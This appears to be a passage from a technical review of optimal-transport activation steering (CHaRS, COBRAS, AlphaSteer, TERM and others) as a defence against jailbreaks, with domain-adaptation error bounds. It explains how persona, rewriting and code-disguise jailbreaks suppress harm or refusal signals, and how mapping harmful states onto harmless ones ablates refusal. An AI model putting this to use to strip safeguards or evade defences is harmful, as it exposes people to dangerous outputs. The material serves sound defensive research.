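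In the example, the squared distances are 36 for each correct pair and 256 and 136 for the wrong ones. With $\lambda = 40$, 98% of the malware cluster goes to the malware refusals, and with $\lambda = 100$ the share falls to 83%. As $\lambda$ grows further, the plan approaches an even split, and both harmful clusters move toward the overall average of the destination, (8, 3).

For a new state $x$, CHaRS blends the translations:

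$$\hat v(x) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(x,a_i)\,v_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(x,a_i)}, \qquad k(x,a_i) = e^{-\|x-a_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Clusters near $x$ get more weight. The method then adds $\alpha\hat v(x)$ to the state, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. With one cluster on each side, the method reduces to the mean shift.

The blend is quite soft. Take a state at (0, 0), the exact centre of the malware cluster, and let $\sigma^2$ be the median squared distance to the cluster centres, which is a common rule. The squared distances are 0 and 100, so the median is 50 and the two weights are 1 and $e^{-1}$, or 73% and 27% of the total. If the plan pairs the clusters exactly, the shift is (1.6, 4.4). The state ends up 2.3 units from its destination, compared with 4.2 for the mean shift, but more than a quarter of its shift comes from the wrong cluster. With more clusters, the value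 of $k$ for the nearest one can be at most $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ times the value for a cluster at the median distance. (The paper's text sets $\sigma$ itself, not $\sigma^2$, to the median squared distance. At large distances this would make the weights almost equal.)

A state halfway between the two clusters gets the plain mean shift. States in the third cluster, at (5, 0), also get it unless that cluster has its own centre. The right number of clusters is hard to know in advance. Abdullaev and colleagues tried up to 15 and found no clear trend.

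The weights also add up to one for every input, so a state far from all the harmful clusters, such as one from an arithmetic question, still gets a full-sized shift.

### COBRAS: the most likely paths between two clouds

COBRAS, which Dalili and colleagues introduced in July 2026, works with individual samples instead of clusters and checks whether the data supports moving a given prompt at all. It starts from a problem that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger posed in 1931, which is to find the most probable paths of a cloud of randomly drifting particles when their final distribution differs from the one that random drift would be expected to produce.

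The answer, now known as a Schrödinger bridge, is the distribution over paths that has the observed start and end but otherwise stays as close as possible to random drift:

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \operatorname{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_0 = p_-,\; P_1 = p_+.$$

$Q$ is the random drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In COBRAS, $p_-$ is the distribution of hidden states that go with undesired behaviour, and $p_+$ is the distribution of those that go with desired behaviour.

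Nobody has to compute the paths themselves. Once the start and end of a path are fixed, the best choice in between is random drift, so only the pairing of starts and ends is left to find. For undesired sample $j$ and desired sample $i$, separated by a distance $d_{ji}$, random drift gives the pair a weight $Q_{ji}$ proportional to $e^{-d_{ji}^2/2\varepsilon}$. The Sinkhorn algorithm then finds a multiplier $\varphi_j$ for each undesired sample and $\psi_i$ for each desired one, so that the table

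$$P_{ji} = \varphi_j\,\psi_i\,Q_{ji}$$

has the correct row and column totals. This is the same calculation as in CHaRS, with samples in place of cluster centres. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the table approaches the ordinary optimal transport plan for squared distance.

The undesired and desired samples don't need to come in matched pairs, because the table covers every combination of the two. One fit by Dalili and colleagues used 1,672 undesired and 1,311 desired samples, or about 2.2 million pairs. Five rounds of rescaling took 13 milliseconds on one A100 graphics processor.

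### Attraction, repulsion and movement on a sphere

The table covers only stored samples, so COBRAS needs a rule for new states. It first scales each state to length 1, then moves it over the surface of a sphere and restores its original length. A straight shift, by contrast, can give a state a length that later layers rarely receive, because hidden states at a given layer have similar lengths. In the four models that Dalili and colleagues steered, the standard deviation of these lengths was at most 8.5% of the mean after the first three layers.

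At a point $x$ on the sphere, the steering field is

$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i^+(x)\,\log_x(h_i^+) \;-\; \sum_j w_j^-(x)\,\log_x(h_j^-).$$

Here $h_i^+$ and $h_j^-$ are the desired and undesired samples, and $\log_x(h)$ is an arrow, not an ordinary logarithm. It starts at $x$, points along the shortest route over the sphere to $h$, and is as long as the angle between them. The first sum attracts the state to desired samples and the second repels it from undesired ones. Suppose the state is at 0° on a circle, with one desired sample at 60° and one undesired sample at −30°. The field is $60 - (-30) = 90$, so the state moves towards 60°.

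The weights sum to one within each set. A sample's weight depends on its closeness to $x$ and on how strongly the fit connects it with samples of the other kind near $x$. Dalili and colleagues set the width of the weighting by the farthest sample in the set, so closeness can favour the nearest sample over the farthest by a factor of at most 1.65, as in CHaRS. Since arrows to distant samples are longer, a distant undesired sample usually repels the state more than a near one. Making all the weights equal made little difference in their tests, so the fitted plan seems to matter less for the direction than the theory might suggest.

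COBRAS uses only the direction of $v(x)$ and sets the length of each step separately:

$$\Delta = \frac{T}{K}\; s(x)\; g\; \theta_0.$$

$T$ is the overall strength, and $K$ is the number of steps, usually ten. $\theta_0$ is the angle between the state and $\mu$, the direction from the average undesired sample to the average desired one. The factor $s(x) = 1/(1+e^{40\cos(x,\mu)})$ weakens the move for states that already point towards $\mu$. With $T = 0.65$ and the gate $g$ fully open, a state whose cosine with $\mu$ is −0.1 moves 61° in total, about 6° per step, while a state with a cosine of +0.1 moves only 1° in total. The method recomputes the field at the new position after each step, so the path can curve.

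### The support gate

The factor $s(x)$ gives no information about whether a prompt resembles the data. An arithmetic question might happen to point away from $\mu$ and get a large push. The support gate $g$ handles this case with the multipliers from the same fit:

$$u(x) = -\log\Big[\sum_j \varphi_j K(x,h_j^-)\;\sum_i \psi_i K(x,h_i^+)\Big].$$

$K$ is a weighting that falls off quickly with distance, so $u$ is large when $x$ is far from the samples. The two sums are multiplied because the density of a Schrödinger bridge at any point along the way is a product of two such terms. Roughly, the product estimates how much of the mass moving between the undesired and desired samples passes near $x$. When the weighting is very narrow, $u$ ranks prompts by the sum of their squared distances to the nearest undesired sample and the nearest desired one.

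Dalili and colleagues compare $u$ for a new prompt with its values on a set of familiar reference prompts. If $r$ is the fraction of reference prompts with a lower $u$, the gate is

$$g = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1-r}{1-p}\right\},$$

where $p$ is a chosen coverage. Suppose there are 500 reference prompts and $p = 0.8$. A new prompt with a higher $u$ than 450 of them has $r = 0.9$, so $g = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5$ and every step is half as long. A prompt that exceeds 400 or fewer gets the full step, and one that exceeds all 500 gets none.

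The gate also weakens steering on some familiar prompts. If new prompts come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, $g$ averages $p + (1-p)/2$, which is 0.9 for $p = 0.8$. COBRAS computes the gate once, at the last token of the prompt, and reuses it for the whole reply. Like the range rule in Activation Transport, the gate leaves unfamiliar prompts largely unsteered, both jailbreaks and benign ones.

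Dalili and colleagues offer a simpler gate that works with any steering method. It measures the distance from the prompt to its 32nd-nearest undesired sample and compares that distance with a reference radius. The gate is 0.5 when the two are equal. With the default settings, the gate is 0.88 if the distance is 1% smaller than the radius and 0.12 if it is 1% larger, so it is close to an on/off switch. One could add it to CHaRS, which has no gate.

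A gate can also test which side of a linear classifier a state falls on, rather than how familiar the state is. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) steers models that control robots, and moves a state only if the classifier places it on the starting side. The classifier assigns every state to a side, however far the state lies from the data. DiMaS then applies the nearest-neighbour rule, but moves the new state only part of the way, because moving it all the way sometimes made the robot fail its task.

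### Learned flows and swapped labels

The flow-based steering of Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, also moves states in several steps, but it learns the direction of each step by gradient descent. A small added network computes a velocity $v_\theta(h,t,c)$ from the current state $h$, the time $t$ and a written description $c$ of the wanted behaviour. The state then takes three steps along this velocity:

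$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{3}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k,\tfrac{kT}{3},c\right).$$

Jin and colleagues train the added network on texts that show the wanted behaviour, while the language model stays frozen. The loss is the usual next-token prediction loss plus a penalty when different descriptions produce similar directions. No term measures transport cost or the match with a destination distribution, so this is not optimal transport. The method assumes that the network can learn where states should go from good example replies alone. A user can describe a behaviour that was absent from training and steer towards it without retraining the network. The network also takes earlier tokens as input, so the hidden states of different tokens can move in different directions.

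In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) first erase a concept from the hidden state. They train an encoder $e$ that compresses a state $x$ into a code, and a decoder $d$ that rebuilds the state from the code and a label $c$, such as toxic or non-toxic. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a measure of statistical dependence between code and label. If both reach zero, the code contains everything about the state except the label. Even a nonlinear classifier could then not recover the label from the code, whereas the linear erasure method LEACE is only guaranteed to stop linear classifiers.

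Decoding with a different label $c'$ turns erasure into steering. Errors in reconstruction would build up over a long reply, so Simai and colleagues keep the original state and add only the difference between the two decodings:

$$h' = h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h),c') - d(e(h),c)\big].$$

In the ideal case with $\beta = 1$, both classes share the same distribution of codes, so swapping labels moves the toxic distribution exactly onto the non-toxic one. The swap is therefore a transport map, though not necessarily the one with the least cost.

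The theory assumes that the label is independent of all other content in the state. This is doubtful for harmful requests, since a prompt about explosives is more likely to be harmful than one about gardening. If topic and harmfulness are correlated, a code that contains no information about harmfulness must also lose some information about the topic. Simai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that small departures from independence caused only small damage in a simulation.

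### What the methods store and cost

| Method | What one fits | What one stores | What varies with the input | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS | Cluster centres and a plan between them | Centres and plan; about 82,000 numbers for ten clusters per side and 4,096 coordinates | Blend of translations | Up to 1.7% lower throughput than a mean shift |
| COBRAS | A plan between individual samples | All the samples and their multipliers; about 12 million numbers in the fit above | Direction, step length and gate | 32% slower decoding, or 7% in a reduced form |
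| Flow-based steering | A velocity network | 97.6 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B | The whole path, token by token | Three passes through the added network per token |
| Nonlinear concept erasure | An encoder and a decoder | Their parameters | The difference between two decodings | One encoder pass and two decoder passes per token |

The percentages come from different set-ups. Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with a mean shift on Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Dalili and colleagues compared COBRAS with no steering on Llama-3.1-8B. For a batch of ten prompts, COBRAS raised the time per decoding step by 32%, from 62.5 to 82.7 milliseconds. Most of this overhead comes from the ten steps COBRAS takes for each token. Using a quarter of the samples reduced the overhead only to 30%, but cutting the steps from ten to two as well reduced it to 7%.

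COBRAS can also run out of memory on large datasets, because its table of pairs grows with the product of the two sample sizes. With 100,000 samples of each kind, the table of distances alone takes 37 gibibytes, and the fit ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor.

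## Where should the hidden state of a harmful input be moved?

A transport map moves hidden states to a destination its designer chooses, and the map can fit well even if that destination is a bad choice. Dalili and colleagues chose helpfulness, truthfulness and non-toxic language as the desired behaviours for COBRAS. For harmful inputs, "neutralize" has at least three meanings, each with a different destination.

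| Destination | What the later layers should do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| States of harmless prompts | Treat the request as an ordinary one | A harmless reply |
| States behind non-toxic text | Continue in inoffensive language | Less toxic output that is just as fluent |
| States of harmful prompts that the model already refuses | Refuse | More refusals of harmful requests, without more refusals of harmless ones |

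These goals can conflict. Polite, accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would meet the goal of inoffensive language but could cause serious harm.

### Harmless states

Harmless prompts are a convenient target because they are easy to collect and the model answers them safely, but moving harmful states towards theirs can remove the signs of harm that a chat model's refusals depend on. Suppose the later layers trigger a refusal whenever some score computed from the state exceeds 5, and that harmful prompts average 8 and harmless ones 2. A mean shift lowers the harmful prompts' scores by 6, which puts most of them below the threshold. The content of the request may well survive, since the later layers can also get it from the states of other tokens, and the model would then process a harmful request without the signal that triggers a refusal.

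A better map makes this worse because, as with erasure, a refusal rule based only on the moved states can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones once their distributions match exactly. A model that wrongly refuses 3% of harmless prompts would then refuse only 3% of harmful ones.

*Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* confirmed that matching the hidden states of harmful prompts to those of harmless ones removes refusal (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026).

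Developers can cause the same failure by accident. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models either to reduce needless refusals or to make them answer in JSON, a standard data format, using vectors computed only from benign data. Both vectors moved harmful prompts towards the harmless region, and all three models complied with more harmful requests. They judged this movement from a two-dimensional plot that distorts distances, so its size is uncertain, but they measured the drop in refusals directly.

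Harmless states might still work as the target if the map changed the request itself, so that a question about poisoning became one about cooking. Optimal transport tends not to do this, because it usually leaves unchanged any feature that is already distributed similarly in the harmful and harmless states.

### Non-toxic states

In the toxicity experiments with Activation Transport, the map moves hidden states from the distribution for toxic sentences to the distribution for non-toxic ones. The aim is to change the language the model produces, so the natural measure is how often its output is toxic. Rodríguez and colleagues did not test refusal.

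A map that moves the hidden states of hostile inputs toward those of civil ones could weaken refusal if the features of hostile language overlap with the signs of harm. A request for help with a threatening letter is both hostile and harmful, and moving its hidden state in this way might remove the features that lead the model to refuse. This is an inference, and the size of the effect would depend on the amount of overlap.

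### Harm and refusal are separate signals

The remaining destination, the states of refused harmful prompts, makes sense if a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that it can. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. At the end of the instruction, the states clustered by harm, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay near the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the prompt, the states clustered by the model's coming response, and those same answered requests lay near the harmless requests it answered.

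Zhao and colleagues then steered harmless instructions along a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Steering along either direction made the models refuse. But when the researchers added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

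Jailbreaks can suppress the harm signal, the refusal signal, or both. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the two signals in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful attack. Prompts that assign the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal. Prompts from an automatic rewriting attack suppressed only the harm signal. Requests disguised as code suppressed both and looked much like benign prompts. The rewriting attack is a problem for any defence that only strengthens the refusal signal, because the model complied even though that signal was already present.

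### Restoring refusal in low-resource languages

The most detailed test of moving states towards refusal uses prompts in many languages rather than jailbreaks. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. In ten languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and Japanese, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts. In six languages with very little (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba), they refused 43.9% of the harmful prompts and only 9.8% of the harmless ones.

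Aziz and colleagues tested whether hidden states in Amharic carry no sign of harm or carry one that fails to produce a refusal. They computed a harm direction from the ten high-resource languages by subtracting the average harmless state from the average harmful one, then scored each prompt by its projection onto this direction. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, often even where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Adding the direction to their hidden states restored many refusals, though a larger amount was needed than in high-resource languages.

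The defence built on this finding first classifies each prompt using ten coordinates derived from the hidden state. Aziz and colleagues trained the classifier on the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method adds a fixed multiple $\lambda$ of the harm direction to the hidden state at one layer. Otherwise, it removes the state's component along that direction.

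The shift $\lambda$ is the distance between the lower quartile of harmless scores and the upper quartile of harmful scores in the high-resource languages. If these quartiles were 2 and 10, $\lambda$ would be 8, and a harmful Swahili prompt with a score of 4 would move to 12. This conditional shift is not an optimal transport map, and it can overshoot. The one-dimensional optimal map would send the Swahili score to the high-resource score of the same rank among harmful prompts, though 32 examples would give only a rough estimate of that rank.

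With the shift, the models refused 67.2% of harmful prompts in the six languages, which closes about half the gap. Refusals of harmless prompts rose to 12.7%. The difference between the two rates, which Aziz and colleagues call selectivity, varied a lot between models:

| Model | No intervention | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
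| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Llama is the exception. Without examples in the target language, the intervention made it less selective than it was with no defence. With the same training data, CAST, an earlier method that also steers conditionally, averaged 33.6, no better than no defence. Another method, AdaSteer, scored only 6.8 because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts.

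Some languages also had poor results that the averages don't show. Qwen still refused only 32.2% of harmful prompts in Amharic. In Yoruba it refused 87.2% of harmful prompts, but also 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8%.

The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. In Gemma, 94% of the harmful prompts that still got an answer were ones that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of such prompts and the method had shifted their hidden states, but the model still answered. A better classifier would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen. The study used ordinary requests in many languages. It did not test prompts written to evade a defence, and Aziz and colleagues do not promise robustness to them.

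### The same push for every prompt

*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the classifier and pushes the hidden state of every prompt towards refusal. The paper reports that in the deeper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, jailbreak prompts lie between the harmless and harmful clusters, so a push towards the harmful cluster should undo part of the attack.

The method adds a fixed vector to the state of the prompt's last token at selected layers, much as a mean shift would. For this vector, Shen and colleagues use the first principal component of the pooled harmful and harmless states instead of the difference between the two averages. The two vectors are close only if harmfulness is the main source of variation in the states. They keep the largest 5% or so of the component's coordinates and set the rest to zero. Shifting all the coordinates protected the model about equally well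 but could sharply reduce the quality of its ordinary answers.

The experiments covered nine models and ten attacks. The share of harmful prompts that got no harmful reply rose from 61.4% to 100% in Llama-3-70B, but only from 63.1% to 78.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. (The results for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B are almost identical throughout, so one set is probably a copying error.) On ordinary instructions, a judge preferred the defended model's answers 47% to 54% of the time, where 50% means no change. A stronger push blocked more attacks but lowered this figure. Reversing the sign of the vector made the models less safe than they were with no vector.

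### A defence without a destination

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, avoid choosing a destination at all. Their method monitors attention entropy at one layer, which measures how widely each token's attention spreads over earlier tokens. It compares the entropy during the reply with the entropy at the end of the prompt. Persistent increases build up a signal $C$ between 0 and 1, which rescales the update $R$ that the layer would normally add to the most recent states:

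$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega R, \qquad \omega = \max(-1,\; 1-\beta C).$$

With $\beta = 2$, a signal of 0.25 halves the update, and a signal of 0.75 halves it and reverses its direction. The direction always comes from the model's own computation, so the method needs no steering vector.

Averaged over seven attacks, TERM raised the share of blocked attacks from 38% to 97% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 41% to 98% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 30% to 89% in Gemma-2-9B. Over-refusal fell in all three models, and in Llama it dropped from 5.6% to 1.4% on benign prompts that touch on sensitive topics. Some other models gained far less protection, such as Qwen3-8B, where the share of blocked attacks rose from 66.7% to 68.4%.

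Reversing a layer's update seems essential to the defence, though it isn't obvious why this should make a model refuse. When Dang and colleagues ruled out negative values of $\omega$, the share of blocked attacks in Llama fell to 42%. They also computed a refusal direction afterwards, purely for analysis, and found that harmful prompts had moved towards it and benign prompts away from it. TERM therefore seems to move harmful prompts towards refusal even though nobody set refusal as the target. It does use some labelled data, because Dang and colleagues chose the layer by how well its entropy separates harmful prompts from school mathematics problems. They leave attacks designed with knowledge of the defence to future work.

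In a retest, Jailbreak Antidote blocked 42% of attacks on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 78% in the original experiments. The two studies used different sets of attacks, which may explain much of the gap. The retest also found slightly more over-refusal in all three models, a side effect that a test on ordinary instructions can easily miss.

### Preserve the harm label and change the response

A map used as a defence should change only whether the model refuses a harmful request, and the hidden state should still represent the request as harmful. The map should therefore preserve the label "harmful" or "harmless", rather than "refused" or "answered". Domain adaptation theory includes a formal version of this condition on labels. The map should move the hidden states of harmful prompts that the model answers to the distribution of harmful prompts that it refuses, and leave those of harmless prompts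 where they are.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, built a method close to this rule, although it adds a refusal vector and does not match distributions. It changes a state $h$ to $h + \lambda\Delta h$, where they fit the matrix $\Delta$ so that $\Delta h$ is nearly zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector $r$ for malicious ones. Suppose all benign states have a second coordinate of 0, all malicious states have a second coordinate of 2, and $r = (1, 3)$. The matrix

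$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5\\ 0 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

then leaves every benign state unchanged and moves every malicious one by exactly $r$ when $\lambda = 1$. A prompt with a second coordinate of 1 gets half the push. A jailbreak that brings the coordinate down to 0 gets none.

That jailbreak shows a limit of the rule, since a map cannot preserve a harm label that the hidden state doesn't encode. Chua and colleagues had the same problem when they fine-tuned models to raise the harm and refusal signals together on harmful inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9%, but the rate for requests disguised as code fell only from 35% to 29%. The hidden states of those requests are almost perpendicular to the harm and refusal directions, so the training had little signal to amplify. Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts in the data used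 to compute the directions. This would help mainly against disguises that the developer has already seen.

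## When does matching two distributions preserve what an input means?

To avoid conditional mismatch, a map must move each hidden state to a point with the same correct response. Domain adaptation theory makes this condition precise and explains why we can't use unlabelled prompts to check whether a map meets it.

### Refusal as a classification problem

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates domain adaptation with a spam filter that learns from someone's work email (the training domain) and then mistakes much of their personal email (the deployment domain) for spam.

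In a defended language model, the classifier is the stack of layers after the map. It receives a hidden state $x$, and $h(x)$ is the probability that the reply will be a refusal. The correct label $f(x)$ is 1 if the model should refuse the request and 0 if it should answer. The training domain consists of states from plainly worded prompts, which the model usually handles correctly. The deployment domain consists of states from jailbreaks and from harmless prompts written in the same style. The map $T$ moves deployment states onto the training domain, in the hope that the later layers will treat them like plain prompts. (Papers on domain adaptation call the training domain the source, although it is the destination of this map.)

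In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) measured how well a frozen classifier detects jailbreaks without a map. Doda trained probes (small classifiers that read hidden states) on the last token of plainly worded prompts, then compared how often they detected the same harmful requests in plain form and inside jailbreak templates. The templates reduced detection from 95.0% to 72.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.6% to 86.9% in Mistral-7B and from 95.0% to 63.6% in OLMo3-7B. The probes also flagged 23% to 36% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics, and lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would have added to these false alarms.

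A language model is only loosely analogous to a classifier. It can begin with a refusal and then comply, though scoring the whole reply avoids this problem. Strictly, $x$ should also include the states of all the other tokens.

The defence also keeps the model's later layers frozen, whereas most domain adaptation methods train a classifier after matching the domains. In *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016), the map moves labelled training points into the deployment domain, where a new classifier is trained on them. The defence instead moves the deployment states and must rely on the frozen layers to process them.

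*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some idea of what is lost by freezing. It examined models whose refusals had weakened after further training on harmless data. At the last token of the prompt template, a probe from the original model kept only 0.38 of its separation between harmful and harmless requests, while a probe refitted to the new states kept 0.67. Part of the loss therefore came from a rearrangement of the states, which a map might reverse, but refitting did not recover the rest.

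### Two bounds on the error

Redko, Habrard and Sebban proved an upper limit on the error in the deployment domain. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + W_1(\hat\mu_{\text{train}},\hat\mu_{\text{dep}}) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{\varsigma'}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{\text{train}}}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{\text{dep}}}}\right) + \lambda.$$

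Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in a domain, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two samples. The next term allows for sampling error. In it, $N$ is the size of each sample and $\varsigma'$ is a constant below $\sqrt 2$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single classifier of the chosen type can have on the two domains.

The theorem assumes that the loss changes no faster than the distance used in $W_1$. Redko and his co-authors measure this distance after transforming the states with a kernel. If the loss changes faster than this distance, a constant multiplies the distance term. The theorem also requires large samples, whose size grows like $\delta^{-(d'+2)}$, where $d'$ is any number above the dimension. With 2,304 coordinates and $\delta = 0.05$, this factor has about 3,000 digits, so for hidden states the bound is useful only for identifying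 what can go wrong.

Han Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replaced $\lambda$ with a term that is easier to interpret:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{dep}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + d_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}(\mu_{\text{train}},\mu_{\text{dep}}) + \min\big\{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{dep}}|,\ \mathbb E_{\text{dep}}|f_{\text{train}}-f_{\text{dep}}|\big\}.$$

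For any two classifiers from the family under study and any threshold, there is a set of inputs on which the classifiers' outputs differ by more than that threshold. The quantity $d_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to such a set, over all pairs of classifiers and all thresholds. The final term measures how often the correct labels for the same state differ between the two domains, averaged over whichever domain gives the smaller value.

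In a defence, the deployment domain in these formulas is the one that the map has already moved, with each state keeping its original label. If the match is perfect, $d_{\tilde{\mathcal H}}$ is zero and the two averages are equal. Call their common value $D$. The triangle inequality then gives a lower limit as well:

$$D - \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{dep}}(h\circ T) \;\le\; D + \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h).$$

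If the later layers make mistakes on 3% of plain prompts and $D$ is 20%, the defended model will make mistakes on between 17% and 23% of deployment prompts. Improving the match cannot move the error rate outside this range.

$D$ is zero if transport preserves the label:

$$P_{\text{dep}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{train}}(y \mid T(x)).$$

Under this condition, minimising the Wasserstein distance is enough for adaptation if the classifier is accurate on the training domain. But Redko and his co-authors say the condition is not a reasonable assumption in practice. Transport depends only on distances, so it can move harmful states onto harmless ones, or send a harmful state and a harmless one to the same point, where no classifier can separate them. Any violation of the condition is called a conditional mismatch.

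### A perfect match with every label wrong

Han Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in one dimension in which the mismatch is total. Let the deployment states be uniform on $(-1, 0)$ and the training states uniform on $(1, 2)$. The correct rules are:

- In the deployment domain, refuse if $x > -1/2$ and answer otherwise.
- In the training domain, refuse if $x < 3/2$ and answer otherwise.

The map $T(x) = x + 2$ turns the first distribution exactly into the second, and it is the optimal map for squared distance because it preserves order. However, a deployment state at −0.1, which calls for refusal, lands at 1.9, where the model answers. A state at −0.9, which calls for an answer, lands at 1.1, where the model refuses. The same happens to every other state, except for the boundary point. (The original example moves both domains onto $(0, 1)$, which is equivalent.)

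A different map would get every label right by adding 2.5 to states below $-1/2$ and 1.5 to states above it.

| Deployment state | Correct response | After adding 2 | Response there | After the label-preserving map | Response there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | Answer | 1.1 | Refuse | 1.6 | Answer |
| −0.6 | Answer | 1.4 | Refuse | 1.9 | Answer |
| −0.4 | Refuse | 1.6 | Answer | 1.1 | Refuse |
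| −0.1 | Refuse | 1.9 | Answer | 1.4 | Refuse |

Both maps match the distributions perfectly and move states by 2 on average. The average squared distance is 4 for the first map and 4.25 for the second, so optimal transport with squared distance selects the first, which gets every label wrong.

The map can introduce errors into a model that needed no defence. A classifier that refuses whenever $x$ lies between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ is correct in both domains, so $\lambda$ is 0 before the map. The map reduces the Wasserstein distance from 2 to 0, but afterwards each point should be refused in one domain and answered in the other. Every classifier then has a total error of exactly 1, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.

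As an example with requests, suppose the coordinate is higher when a prompt sounds calmer, and that among plain prompts, harmful requests sound more alarming than harmless ones. Now suppose a role-play format lowers the coordinate for all prompts. Attackers use the format to present harmful requests as routine professional audits, and novelists use it for violent crime scenes, so here the harmful requests sound calmer than the harmless ones. The optimal map preserves order, so it sends the fake audits to where calm, harmless plain prompts lie and the crime scenes to where alarming, harmful ones lie. The model then answers the fake audits and refuses the crime scenes.

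Half of the states in each domain should lead to refusal, so the failure is not caused by a change in class proportions, though such a change can also cause errors.

Redko and his co-authors recommend a penalty that is larger when the plan sends states of different classes to the same destination. It adds up the square root of the probability that each class sends to each destination. A destination that receives 0.01 from one class adds 0.1 to the penalty, while one that receives 0.005 from each of two classes adds about 0.14. This doesn't help in the example, because adding 2 keeps the classes apart but sends each one to the wrong place. To prevent that, the penalty would also have to use the labels of the destination states.

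### Jailbreaks that transport can undo

Brenier's theorem gives a condition under which transport preserves labels. Suppose a jailbreak template changes the hidden state of a plain request from $x$ to $S(x)$, and the same mix of requests appears with and without the template. If $S$ is an optimal map for squared distance, then the optimal map back is its inverse. This inverse sends each templated request back to the hidden state of its plain version, so it preserves the label.

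A template that adds the same vector to every state meets this condition, however long the vector is, and a mean shift is enough to undo it. A template that stretches the states along perpendicular axes also meets the condition. The template in the two-interval example doesn't, because it lowers harmful requests by 1.5 and harmless ones by 2.5, so the two classes swap sides.

A defender can look for this problem by writing the same requests in both forms. For any two requests with plain states $x$ and $y$, an optimal map must satisfy

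$$(S(x)-S(y))\cdot(x-y) \ge 0.$$

In the example, plain states at 1.4 and 1.6 become −0.1 and −0.9, so the product of the differences is $0.8 \times (-0.2) = -0.16$. A negative product means the optimal map can't return every request to its own plain state. This doesn't always change a label, since two harmful requests can swap plain states and both remain labelled harmful. In more than one dimension, passing the check doesn't guarantee that a map is optimal, because an optimal map must also satisfy a similar condition for larger groups of requests.

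### What a defender would have to label

Unlabelled states can't reveal a conditional mismatch, because both maps in the table produce exactly the same distribution. *Discriminative Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2020) makes this point about the label term in a Wasserstein bound and proposes labelling some deployment examples. The survey by Redko, Morvant and colleagues marks every Wasserstein bound it compares as containing a term that can't be estimated.

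Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, identify a further problem. The disagreement term compares the labels that the two domains give to the same state. If jailbreak states lie in a region that plain prompts never reach, the training domain has no label there, and the term can take arbitrary values. Chen and Xia instead compare labels along the transport plan. With labels of 0 and 1, their estimate is

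$$\hat D = \sum_{i,j} \hat\gamma_{ij}\,|y_i-y_j|,$$

where $\hat\gamma_{ij}$ is the probability that the plan moves between deployment example $i$ and training example $j$. If a plan pairs 200 wrapped prompts with 200 plain ones and 30 pairs have different labels, $\hat D$ is 15%.

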